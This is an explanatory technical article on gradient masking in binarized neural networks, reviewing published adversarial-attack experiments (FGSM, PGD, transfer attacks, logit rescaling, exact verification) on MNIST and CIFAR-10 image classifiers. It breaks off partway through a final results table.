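# Gradient masking and the apparent adversarial robustness of binarized neural networks

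## Binarized networks, adversarial attacks and how a gradient can mislead

A binarized neural network is one whose weights and activations can take only two values, usually +1 and −1, in most or all layers. The weights are the numbers a network learns, and the activations are the outputs its units pass from one layer to the next. An ordinary, full-precision network keeps both as floating-point numbers, typically of 32 bits each. Binarization reduces memory and computation enough for a network to run on a phone or an embedded controller, where an attacker may be able to examine its internals.

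A small, deliberate change to a picture, often too small to notice, can make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017), presented at ICLR in 2018, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa ran standard attacks of this kind on binarized networks and found that some failed far more often than on full-precision ones. This was partly because the attacks rely on the network's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the network's error. A binarized network's gradient can be a poor guide even when some altered pictures would fool the network, a problem known as gradient masking.

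### Two-valued weights and a stand-in derivative

Storing each weight in one bit instead of 32 reduces weight storage by a factor of up to 32. It also makes the arithmetic simpler. The product of two numbers that are each +1 or −1 is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. If the hardware writes −1 as a 0 bit, the logical operation XNOR gives 1 exactly where two bits agree, so a weighted sum over n inputs is twice the number of agreements, minus n. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) packed 32 such values into one register and evaluated 32 connections with three instructions. Their network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ran seven times faster than with an unoptimized graphics-card routine. In *XNOR-Net*, Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016) reported a 58-fold gain for convolutions, measured in high-precision operations rather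 than running time.

Binarization caused a modest loss in accuracy on small tasks. In a comparison by Courbariaux and colleagues, the better of two binarized networks had an error rate of 0.96 percent on MNIST, against 0.94 percent for a full-precision network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the error rates were 10.15 percent for a binarized network and 7.62 percent for the best full-precision one. The input images keep their usual 8-bit pixels, so an attacker can still change each pixel slightly.

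Binarization makes a network difficult to train. It passes a real number r through the sign function, which returns +1 for r ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. This function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, multiplies derivatives layer by layer from the output back, so a zero derivative at one layer makes the gradient zero for the layers before it. The exact gradient therefore provides no signal for training a network of sign functions.

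Courbariaux and colleagues got round this in two steps. They kept a real-valued copy of every weight, between −1 and 1, and took its sign only when the network computed an output. Many small updates could then accumulate in the copy until it crossed zero and the binary weight flipped. For the backward pass they used a straight-through estimator, a rule that puts a simple stand-in where the useless derivative would be. If q = sign(r), and g_q is the gradient that arrives at q from the later layers, the rule is

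g_r = g_q if |r| ≤ 1, and g_r = 0 otherwise.

If r = 0.4 and the incoming gradient is −0.3, the rule passes on −0.3. If r = 1.6, it passes on 0, although q is +1 in both cases.

The idea goes back to lectures by Geoffrey Hinton in 2012, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville described it as a heuristic in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). The name now covers several rules. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude version, which sets the derivative to 1, from one derived from a probabilistic model of the unit. The choice can matter a good deal. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stayed below roughly 93 percent with the crude rule in the hidden layer, but rose above 98 percent with another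 estimator in that layer.

An attacker who needs the gradient with respect to the pixels faces the same flat steps and uses the same workaround. Galloway and colleagues backpropagated through their networks' quantization with a straight-through estimator, so a white-box attack on such a network follows a substitute for the true gradient. The problem comes from binarizing the activations, which lie on the path from pixel to loss. The weights are constant during an attack, so taking their sign does not interrupt that path. Under the rule above, a unit whose input lies beyond ±1 sends no gradient back to the pixels, even if a permitted change to the image would flip the unit's output.

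### Attacks that follow the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The most common limit on the size of the change is the perturbation bound ε, the most that the attack may change any one pixel when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Most later work starts from this explanation. If a single unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the unit's sum by ε·m·n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05 the sum grows by almost 4, though no pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range. Galloway and colleagues thought of binarized networks as a natural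 defense partly because a stack of sign functions looks very far from linear.

The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as a network with parameters θ gives less probability to the correct label y of picture x. The attack computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attack shifts every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. With ε = 0.25, it raised a simple one-layer classifier's error rate on MNIST to 99.9 percent.

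Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Attackers usually begin from a random point within this bound and may restart many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the procedure 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture assumes that gradients show how to increase the loss, and they based it on full-precision networks.

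The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), uses an optimizer to search for the image closest to the original, by Euclidean distance, that the network puts in a class the attacker chooses. It sets no fixed bound on that distance. It measures progress by the gap between logits, the class scores a network produces before softmax turns them into probabilities.

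All three are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and usually relies on a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs, builds adversarial examples against the substitute with a method such as FGSM, and sends them to the target. This works because different models tend to misclassify the same examples. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough to train an effective substitute. At ε = 0.3, a digit classifier on Amazon's cloud service misclassified 96 percent of the resulting examples, and one on Google's misclassified 89 percent.

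The main defense is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Mądry and colleagues treated the task as a min-max problem, in which the parameters θ are chosen to minimize the average, over the data, of the largest loss any permitted perturbation can cause. They used PGD to approximate that largest loss. Their MNIST network kept more than 89 percent accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent.

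### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. This happens under gradient masking, where the model's gradient is of little use for finding those examples. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The paper's plainest example is a defender who replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier. This classifier has no useful gradient, but it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples built on a smooth imitation of it.

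Masking can also arise during training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes two ways adversarial training with a one-step attack can succeed. The network can become robust near its training images, or it can change so that the one-step attack produces weak adversarial examples. The second outcome does occur, as one-step attacks on networks trained this way produced images that even undefended models classified easily.

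In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defenses and found that seven relied on masking. They use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defense's design, and they distinguish three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense has a step without a usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary from one pass to the next because the defense draws random numbers at test time, so a single sample misestimates the direction. Vanishing or exploding gradients become extremely small or extremely large as they are propagated back through a long computation.

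A binarized network could have any of these gradient problems. Its sign functions have no usable derivative, some versions draw their binary weights at random on each pass, and its logits can grow large enough to flatten the softmax. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, rule out the first two for networks without randomness and attribute the problem to vanishing or exploding gradients. They reason that a network that can be trained from scratch must have workable gradients. That argument is not quite sufficient, because a stand-in gradient that is right on average over thousands of training steps may still be wrong for a particular image. However, using a stand-in does not in itself mask the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke several defenses by using one where the defender had removed the derivative.

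The most telling sign of gradient masking in the list by Athalye and colleagues is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack, so the best white-box attack cannot be weaker. When examples built on a substitute model fool the target more often than examples built on the target itself, adversarial examples exist that the attack using the target's own gradient missed. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports this result for a network adversarially trained with ε = 0.15. FGSM at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10 percent of the time with the network's own gradient and 39 percent with a substitute's.

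The other four signs rest on similar logic:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. Many small steps with a fresh gradient each time should find at least what one large step finds; if they do not, the search has probably got stuck at a local optimum.
- Attacks with no bound on the perturbation fall short of complete success. An attacker free to change everything can swap in a picture of something else, so any shortfall is the attack's fault.
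- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more within the bound, turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A working gradient should beat blind luck.
- A larger bound brings no more success. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller bound is still allowed under the larger one, along with many new ones.

Gradient masking does not always produce all of its usual signs. Gupta and Ajanthan tested binarized networks on CIFAR-10 and found that black-box attacks did better than white-box ones and that extra iterations did not help, both signs of masking, but increasing the perturbation bound revealed nothing suspicious. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that gradients are not masked.

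### Saturation, and the defense that relied on it

Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). As Gupta and Ajanthan explain, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the pixels is the product of an error signal, p − y, and a matrix that holds the effect of each pixel on each logit. Here y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the error signal is zero, the gradient vanishes, whatever the matrix contains.

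If a ten-class network gives the true class a logit 5 above nine equal rivals, the true class gets probability 1 / (1 + 9e⁻⁵) = 0.943. The error signal for that class has size 0.057, which is large enough for an attack to use. Multiplying all logits by four raises the lead to 20 and shrinks the error to 9e⁻²⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. 32-bit arithmetic can't represent so small a difference just below 1, so the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the error for the true class to exactly 0. The scaling changes neither the predicted class nor which pictures would change it, but it removes the part of the gradient that would push the true class down. The remaining gradient comes from the rivals, whose error signals are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ each. Past a lead of roughly 100, those also round to zero, so FGSM takes the sign of zero at every pixel and returns the original picture.

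The factor of four is realistic. Galloway and colleagues measured logits about four times as large in a small binarized network as in its full-precision counterpart. They attributed this to weights of ±1, which are far larger than the weights a network normally learns, and compared the effect with defensive distillation, a defense that had already failed for this reason.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed defensive distillation on the grounds that large gradients let small input changes do damage, so a defender should shrink them. The defender first trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, such as 100. The defender then uses that network's output probabilities on the training images as labels for a second network with the same architecture, also trained at temperature T. When using the second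 network, the defender sets the temperature back to 1. On MNIST, the success rate of the attack tested in the paper fell from about 95 percent to under 0.5 percent, and the gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

That last number should have been a warning, because a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and the division is removed after training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the total size of the logits at 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. They modified the attack that distillation had stopped by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax and making two smaller changes. The modified attack reached the target class on 96.4 percent of images, compared with 86 percent on an undefended network. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which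 avoids the saturated softmax by working on logits, succeeded every time on the distilled network. On MNIST it needed an average distortion of 2.2, compared with 1.76 for an undefended network.

Dividing the logits by T should also make FGSM work against distillation, but it does not. Carlini and Wagner reported this and wrote that they could not explain it.

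## The 2018 experiments: attacks with and without the network's own gradient

To avoid being misled by gradient masking, Galloway and colleagues attacked their networks with a substitute model's gradient as well as the networks' own, and built a version of the binarized network whose logits stay at an ordinary size.

### Four kinds of network

Galloway and colleagues adapted their small networks from a tutorial for CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks. The network in a copy of the tutorial code on GitHub has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters called kernels across the image, and one linear layer that produces the logits. The 2018 networks had 64, 128 or 256 kernels in the first layer and twice that number in each later convolutional layer. The first layer kept its floating-point weights and activations, so binarization began after it. Training lasted 15 epochs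 (passes through the training images) on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

The paper gives each kind of network a letter:

- A is the full-precision network.
- B is the plain binary network, with weights and activations of ±1 in its hidden layers.
- C is the scaled binary network. It is built like B, but each hidden layer also has a small learned scalar, a single number that shrinks the layer's output.
- S is a scaled binary network that draws the weights of its third convolutional layer at random each time it classifies an image.

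A plus sign after the letter means the network also had adversarial training. On unaltered MNIST digits, A misclassified about 1.1 percent, C about 1.2 percent and B about 2.3 percent. The scalar therefore removed most of the error that binarization added on this task.

### One attack, two sources of gradient

The white-box test used FGSM with the target network's own gradient. The transfer attack used a substitute, a two-layer network with 200 hidden units, first trained on 150 images held back from the test set. The attacker then enlarged the training set in six rounds, each time adding copies of the images shifted in the directions to which the substitute was most sensitive, then retraining the substitute.

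Both attacks use FGSM with the same bound and differ only in which network's gradient sets the direction of the perturbation. The table gives adversarial accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, averaged over four runs, for networks without adversarial training.

| Network | Own gradient, 64 kernels | 128 | 256 | Substitute's gradient, 64 kernels | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-precision | 22% | 18% | 17% | 79% | 78% | 73% |
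| B, plain binary | 59% | 70% | 78% | 46% | 55% | 39% |
| C, scaled binary | 15% | 11% | 16% | 51% | 56% | 54% |

As expected, attacks on the full-precision and scaled binary networks did far more damage when they used the network's real gradient than when they used an imitation of the network. For the plain binary network, attacks using the imitation did more damage at every width. With 256 kernels, it classified 78 percent of the digits correctly when the attacker had full access to it, but only 39 percent when the attacker had to learn its behavior from its outputs.

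This reversal is the main warning sign of gradient masking, and the 78 percent accuracy measures only how badly FGSM did with the network's own gradient. That attack caused the network to misclassify 22 percent of the digits, while FGSM with the substitute's gradient caused it to misclassify 61 percent. FGSM with the network's own gradient therefore missed an adversarial example within the bound for at least about 39 percent of the digits.

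Like the plain version, the scaled binary network has binary hidden weights and activations, and it uses the same sign functions and straight-through estimator. Yet adding the scalar reduced accuracy under white-box FGSM from 59–78 percent to 11–16 percent, slightly below that of the full-precision network. Binary weights and activations are therefore not enough to resist FGSM.

The transfer results fit this reading. At 64 and 128 kernels, the plain and scaled networks were within a few points of each other when the gradient came from another network, so they were probably about equally vulnerable all along. Both did clearly worse than the full-precision network.

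The scalar is an imperfect control because the networks with and without it were trained separately. They had different error rates on clean images, so the scalar changed what they learned as well as the size of their logits. A cleaner test would rescale the logits of a single trained network, as later researchers did.

The plain network's accuracy under white-box FGSM also rose with its width, from 59 to 78 percent, with no such rise under transfer attacks. A wider layer sums more ±1 terms, which could make its outputs larger and the masking worse. This explanation is a guess, because Galloway and colleagues report the size of the logits only for the 64-kernel network.

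### Adversarial training on binary weights

Oddly, adversarial training lowered the plain binary network's accuracy under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3, from 59, 70 and 78 percent to 31, 45 and 58 percent. Galloway and colleagues had trained the network on FGSM examples for the last 5 of its 15 epochs. The same training raised the full-precision network's accuracy to between 63 and 72 percent.

Their explanation is that the binary networks had almost stopped learning by the time adversarial training began. During training, the real-valued copies of the weights drift away from zero, so fewer updates are large enough to flip a sign. But if adversarial training began too early, the network might fail to learn the clean images.

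That may be why the training did not help, but it does not explain why accuracy fell so far. The transfer results suggest that the training partly unmasked the gradient. Accuracy against the substitute's examples fell only slightly, from 46 to 42 percent at 64 kernels and from 55 to 52 percent at 128. At both widths the white-box attack became stronger than the transfer attack, as expected of an attack that uses the network's own gradient. On this reading, the training left the network about as vulnerable as before but made FGSM more effective against it.

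PGD training worked much better. Galloway and colleagues trained full-precision and scaled binary networks against 40-step PGD, then attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.3. With 64 kernels, the scaled binary network kept 67 percent accuracy and the full-precision network 80 percent. With 256 kernels, the two were nearly equal, at 85.6 and 85 percent. This is the paper's best evidence that a binarized network can be made robust, and it suggests that the robustness comes from adversarial training and sufficient width, with no measurable benefit from binarization. The test was also lenient, because FGSM is weaker than the attack used in training, and the paper reports no results for PGD as an attack.

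### Large logits and a broken slope

Galloway and colleagues suspected two kinds of gradient masking in plain binary networks. One was saturation from the fourfold larger logits, which they found by tracking the size of activations and logits in the 64-kernel network. The scaled version's logits were normal in size.

They also plotted the logits for a single handwritten 1 as they increased an FGSM perturbation. Moving the softmax temperature between 0.6 and 0.7 reversed the direction of change that produced an adversarial example. This did not happen with full-precision networks. Since the temperature does not affect which images fool a network, the reversal must have come from the gradient that FGSM was following.

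The other kind of masking, which they thought harder to overcome, comes from the jumps in the network's output. They illustrated it with a toy problem, the logical function AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. They trained a network with three hidden layers of two units each and binarized only the middle layer. It learned a reasonable boundary between the two answers, but its derivative, which is how much the output changes for a small change in one input, had sharp edges and peaks that kept changing shape during training. With four units per layer, only two small regions of the derivative still carried a signal. That signal pointed in a poor direction, and an attacker who had used up both regions would have to guess.

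The toy network shows that a model can classify well and still have a useless derivative. Galloway and colleagues also concluded from it that the binarized network's boundary fits the true function better and is less susceptible to adversarial examples. This is a claim about real robustness, and a problem with two inputs is weak evidence for it. Their MNIST results suggest otherwise. If binarization improved the boundary, the scaled binary network should have done better than the full-precision one under transfer attacks, which don't use the target's own gradient, but it did worse at every width.

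### Random weights as a defense

Galloway and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on 90,000 images, enough to push every test digit toward each of the nine wrong classes. Full-precision and binary networks did about equally well for the first 10 to 20 iterations, but then the full-precision networks' accuracy fell sharply. By 100 iterations, all but two of them had zero accuracy, and the best had 1.8 percent. The plain binary network still had 7 percent accuracy with 64 kernels and 22 percent with 256.

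The random networks did better still. After 100 iterations, S kept 71 percent accuracy with 64 kernels, 57 percent with 128 and 46 percent with 256.

The randomness here is part of the defense. Each weight w in the third convolutional layer has a real-valued copy, and on every forward pass the network sets the weight to +1 with probability

P(+1) = min(1, max(0, (w + 1) / 2)),

and to −1 otherwise. A copy at 0.4 gives +1 on 70 percent of passes, and a copy at 1 gives +1 every time. Courbariaux and colleagues had drawn weights this way during training. Galloway and colleagues kept doing so at test time, so that an iterative attack would face a slightly different network at each step. A direction that hurts one draw may do little to the next, and they compared the attacker's task to a wild goose chase. The random networks took three to four times as many epochs to train.

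This explanation of why the defense works also describes masking by stochastic gradients. An attacker can get a steadier direction by averaging the gradient over many draws, but the 2018 tests did not include this attack. Galloway and colleagues nonetheless presented the S networks as free of gradient masking because the learned scalar had dealt with the large logits, though the scalar does nothing about the noise. They contrast the 256-kernel S network's 46 percent, "without" masking, with the plain network's 22 percent, "with" it.

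Extending the attack to 1,000 iterations lowered the 64-kernel S network's accuracy from 71 to 38 percent. Plain binary networks, with and without adversarial training, were at 19 percent. These must have been wide networks, since the narrow ones were already below that at 100 iterations. The attack is unbounded, so by Athalye and colleagues' criterion neither figure can be read as the share of digits that are safe. Galloway and colleagues noted that 1,000 iterations took about a hundred times as long as training the networks, so the defense at least made this attack slow.

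Surprisingly, the S networks became easier to attack as they got wider, while their error on clean images fell from 8 percent to 3 percent. This may be because the better-trained networks had more weights near ±1, where the draw is hardly random. If so, the noise from the draw both protected the narrower networks and made them less accurate.

The advantage disappeared under transfer attacks. Galloway and colleagues tested only S networks that had trained against PGD for 40 epochs, and these kept 56, 68 and 78 percent accuracy at the three widths. Full-precision networks with no adversarial training kept 79, 78 and 73 percent, and the best full-precision network, trained on FGSM examples, kept 80 percent. Even with the stronger training, the S networks drew level only at the largest width. Galloway and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training, which they did not try on full-precision networks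 in this test, would probably have improved those networks too.

### A "third benefit"

In the abstract for their ICLR poster, Galloway and colleagues proposed robustness as a "third benefit" of very low precision, after lower memory use and faster computation. They claimed that low-precision networks resist some attacks better than full-precision networks and, at worst, perform equally well. They also compared binary networks without the scalar to defensive distillation and warned of a false notion of security. In the conclusion, they added that binarization alone brought no substantial improvement against one-step attacks. They based their case for robustness on the networks with random weights, which scored 71 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 1.8 percent for the best full-precision network.

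The claim that binary networks perform at least as well as full-precision ones does not hold on MNIST. Against the substitute's examples, the widest plain binary network was 34 points behind the full-precision network, and the scaled network was 19 points behind. The paper calls these results competitive, which overstates them.

It also describes binary networks as slightly more robust on CIFAR-10, where it reports only the transfer attack. This is true of networks trained on FGSM examples, where the scaled binary ones kept 24 to 28 percent accuracy, compared with 17 to 22 percent for full-precision ones. Without adversarial training, the full-precision networks did better, at 22 to 23 percent against 20 to 21. These differences are small, and guessing among ten classes would score 10 percent. The bound of 0.3 is also very large for color photographs, about ten times the 0.031 that Athalye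 and colleagues used to test most CIFAR-10 defenses. Even the full-precision networks classified only about 64 percent of clean images correctly.

The CIFAR-10 results leave out the plain binary network, so readers can't check them for the reversal that revealed its gradient masking on MNIST. They also include no white-box results for any kind of network. The paper's repository, as listed in Ecosyste.ms' *cleverhans-attacking-bnns*, includes a script for white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, but the paper gives no numbers from it.

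Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) ran white-box attacks on binarized CIFAR-10 networks in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. They criticized the 2018 paper for demonstrating robustness only on MNIST and for using stochastic quantization, though the second criticism applies only to the S networks. Their own binarized network was deterministic and classified 79 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 89 percent for a full-precision network. The table shows each network's accuracy under four attacks.

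| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Full-precision | Binary weights only | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% |
| BIM, an iterative form of FGSM | 7% | 7% | 66% |
| SPSA, which uses no gradient | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 3% | 5% | 11% |

SPSA estimates a direction for changing the image by comparing the network's outputs for slightly different versions of it. With the same limit as FGSM and BIM, about 0.03 per pixel, it reduced the fully binarized network's accuracy from 66 to 16 percent. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy further but changed some pixels more, with the largest change in each image averaging 0.08. The network with binary weights and ordinary activations was as easy to fool as the full-precision one, so the masking comes from the binarized activations.

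A fifth attack, ZOO, is relevant to the broken slope in the AND network. It estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. Bernhard and colleagues explain that when activations are coarse, a small change may leave them all where they were, making the measured slope zero, or push one over a threshold, making the slope enormous. ZOO left a network with two-bit weights and activations at 83 percent accuracy, while BIM, which backpropagates with a straight-through estimator, cut the same network to 6 percent. So at two bits, the jumps defeated the attack that measured the slope directly but barely hindered the one that used an approximate gradient. The jumps may matter more with one-bit activations, which are coarser. But the two attacks that did best on the fully binarized network, SPSA and Carlini-Wagner, both bypass the softmax by measuring progress with the gap between logits. Their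 success is what we would expect if saturation caused much of the masking.

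## Later tests: repaired gradients, combinatorial search and exact verification

If large logits spoil the gradient, an attacker can scale them down before the softmax. This doesn't change the predicted class, so any adversarial example found this way also fools the original network. Gupta and Ajanthan did this to binarized networks much larger than those of 2018 and reduced accuracy below 3 percent on every one that had not been adversarially trained, which shows that those networks were not robust. When an attack fails on some images, only an exhaustive search or a proof can settle whether adversarial examples exist for them.

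### Rescaling the logits

Suppose the attacker multiplies the logits z by a positive number β, so that the probabilities become p(β) = softmax(βz). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is then

∂L/∂x = ψ(β) · β · J.

Here ψ(β) = p(β) − y is the error signal, and the Jacobian J is the matrix of each pixel's effect on each logit, which does not depend on β. A smaller β makes the softmax less certain, which enlarges the error signal, but it also shrinks the factor in front of J. In the earlier ten-class example, where the true class leads its rivals by 20, β times the size of the true class's error is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ at β = 1, 0.055 at β = 0.1 and 0.0009 at β = 0.001.

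FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken them unless it rounds to zero. But a very small β also changes the gradient's direction. It evens out the class probabilities, so the attack pushes toward all the wrong classes equally instead of favoring the nearest one. This may be why a fixed β of 0.1 weakened PGD against an adversarially trained full-precision network, which kept 61 percent accuracy instead of 49. That network's error signal was already large, so a small β was unnecessary.

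Gupta and Ajanthan propose two ways to choose β. The first sets β to one divided by the mean singular value of J, estimated from 100 test images. The singular values measure how strongly J stretches or shrinks a signal in different directions, so this scaling keeps an error signal roughly the same size on its way back to the pixels. The method then lowers β where necessary to keep the true class's probability below 0.99. With ten classes, a β below 6.8/γ guarantees this, where γ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits. In the example above, γ is 20, so the limit is 0.34.

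The second method tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one that maximizes the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. The Hessian vanishes when β is zero and again when β is so large that the softmax saturates, so the best value lies in between. The argument for this method assumes a differentiable network, but the method also worked on fully binarized networks, which are not differentiable. Both methods are fast. One FGSM example took 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with the first method and 0.093 with the second.

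The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for two standard architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. "Weights only" means the activations keep their ordinary values. The last column uses the first method.

| Network | Clean images | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full-precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, weights only | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
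| ResNet-18, fully binarized | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full-precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, weights only | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, fully binarized | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The fully binarized VGG-16 looked the most robust of the six networks, yet almost every image it classified correctly had an adversarial example within the bound. More computing power would not have revealed this quickly, since 20 random restarts of the gradient attack still left its accuracy at 59 percent. Attacking without gradients would not have revealed it quickly either, since Square Attack, which changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, left accuracy at 17 percent.

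The scaled attack still uses a straight-through estimator to pass its gradient through the sign functions. Its success means that, on these networks, the estimator was accurate enough to guide the attack once the logits were smaller. The jumps in the sign functions, which Galloway and colleagues thought were harder to overcome than saturation, did not protect the networks.

Bernhard and colleagues found that masking comes from binarized activations, but here PGD failed on weights-only networks, which have ordinary activations. The mean singular value of J was 35 in the weights-only ResNet-18 and 8 in the full-precision one, so binary weights alone can make the logits very sensitive to the pixels. This effect probably depends on how the network is built and trained.

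### Where rescaling made little difference

Gupta and Ajanthan attribute the improvement to scaling turning zero entries in the gradient into non-zero ones. Their measurements support this for the weights-only ResNet-18, where between 21 and 37 percent of the entries must have been zero before scaling. But the fully binarized ResNet-18 had almost no zero entries before scaling, and scaling still reduced its accuracy under attack from 8.57 percent to 0.03 percent. Its average error signal was also no smaller than the full-precision network's. Zeros therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A gradient can be non-zero at every pixel and still point the wrong way, for example when only the tiny errors for the rival classes remain after rounding. Gupta and Ajanthan give these measurements only for ResNet-18, so the cause may differ in VGG-16, where PGD did worst.

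On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they found no gradient masking. Binarized networks for that task usually keep their first and last layers in full precision and use learned scalars in each layer, and ordinary FGSM and PGD broke them completely. This matches the 2018 result for the scaled binary network, which white-box FGSM fooled as easily as a full-precision one.

Gradient scaling also made little difference after adversarial training. Gupta and Ajanthan trained a full-precision ResNet-18 and three versions with only the weights binarized against PGD on CIFAR-10. The binarized versions kept 41 to 43 percent accuracy under ordinary PGD, and scaling lowered that by at most two points, to between 39 and 42 percent. The full-precision network kept 47 to 49 percent. A network with binarized weights can therefore resist strong attacks, but binarization seems to have reduced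 robustness here. All these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, and none of the adversarially trained networks had binary activations.

### Searching without a gradient

Each unit in a binarized network makes a yes-or-no decision by comparing a sum with a threshold, so linear inequalities can describe the network exactly. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, used this to write the attack as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each pixel's change is a variable between −ε and ε, each hidden unit has a variable that is 0 or 1, and the solver maximizes the target class's score minus that of the class first predicted. If the solver finishes, the result is the best possible attack, but at ε = 0.01 the average time rose from 27 seconds for two layers of 100 units to 777 seconds for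 two layers of 200. Their faster method, IProp, first finds which outputs of the last hidden layer would most favor the target class. It then works back to the pixels one layer at a time, solving a small integer program at each layer for the outputs that would produce as many of the wanted ones as possible. Each round aims to flip only a few units in the last hidden layer and keeps the new perturbation only if the score improves. With three minutes per image, IProp changed more predictions than iterated FGSM on nearly all the small MNIST networks they tried. Their version of FGSM followed the gap between logits, so softmax saturation cannot explain its failures, and the stand-in derivative is a more likely cause. However, Gupta and Ajanthan's scaled PGD, which is also a gradient attack, later changed more predictions than IProp on an MNIST network with five hidden layers.

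### Exact verification

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, translate the network, the image and the perturbation bound into one logical formula. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for true-or-false values that make the formula true. Any such values describe an adversarial example, a permitted perturbation that gives a wrong class a higher score than the right one. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the image counts toward the network's verifiable accuracy. The solver uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect its results.

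Binarized networks translate fairly directly into logical constraints. Each hidden unit becomes a counting rule whose output is true when at least b of its inputs, some of them negated, are true. Earlier verifiers expanded every such rule into many simple clauses. Jia and Rinard built a solver that handles the counts directly. They also trained networks to be easy to verify by setting most weights to zero and penalizing large values of b. On their larger CIFAR-10 network, the penalty cut the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.01 seconds.

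These networks are unusual. In those trained at 8/255, 87 to 98 percent of the weights are zero, and the first step rounds every pixel to one of 17 levels. Their true robustness may therefore differ from that of the 2018 networks or of Gupta and Ajanthan's.

Without adversarial training, the smaller CIFAR-10 networks had a verifiable accuracy of zero on a sample of 40 images at a bound of only 2/255. With it, the result depended heavily on the stand-in derivative. Jia and Rinard replaced the usual rule, which cuts off inputs r beyond ±1, with

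g_r = (1 − tanh²(αr)) · g_q,

which fades out gradually. With α = 1, a unit with r = 1.6 passes back 15 percent of the gradient that reaches it. In the tuned version, they reset α at the start of each training epoch to the value that made PGD most successful. The table gives results for their larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, with the same rule used in training and in the attack.

| Stand-in derivative | Clean images | PGD | Verifiable accuracy |
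|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, cut off at ±1 | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
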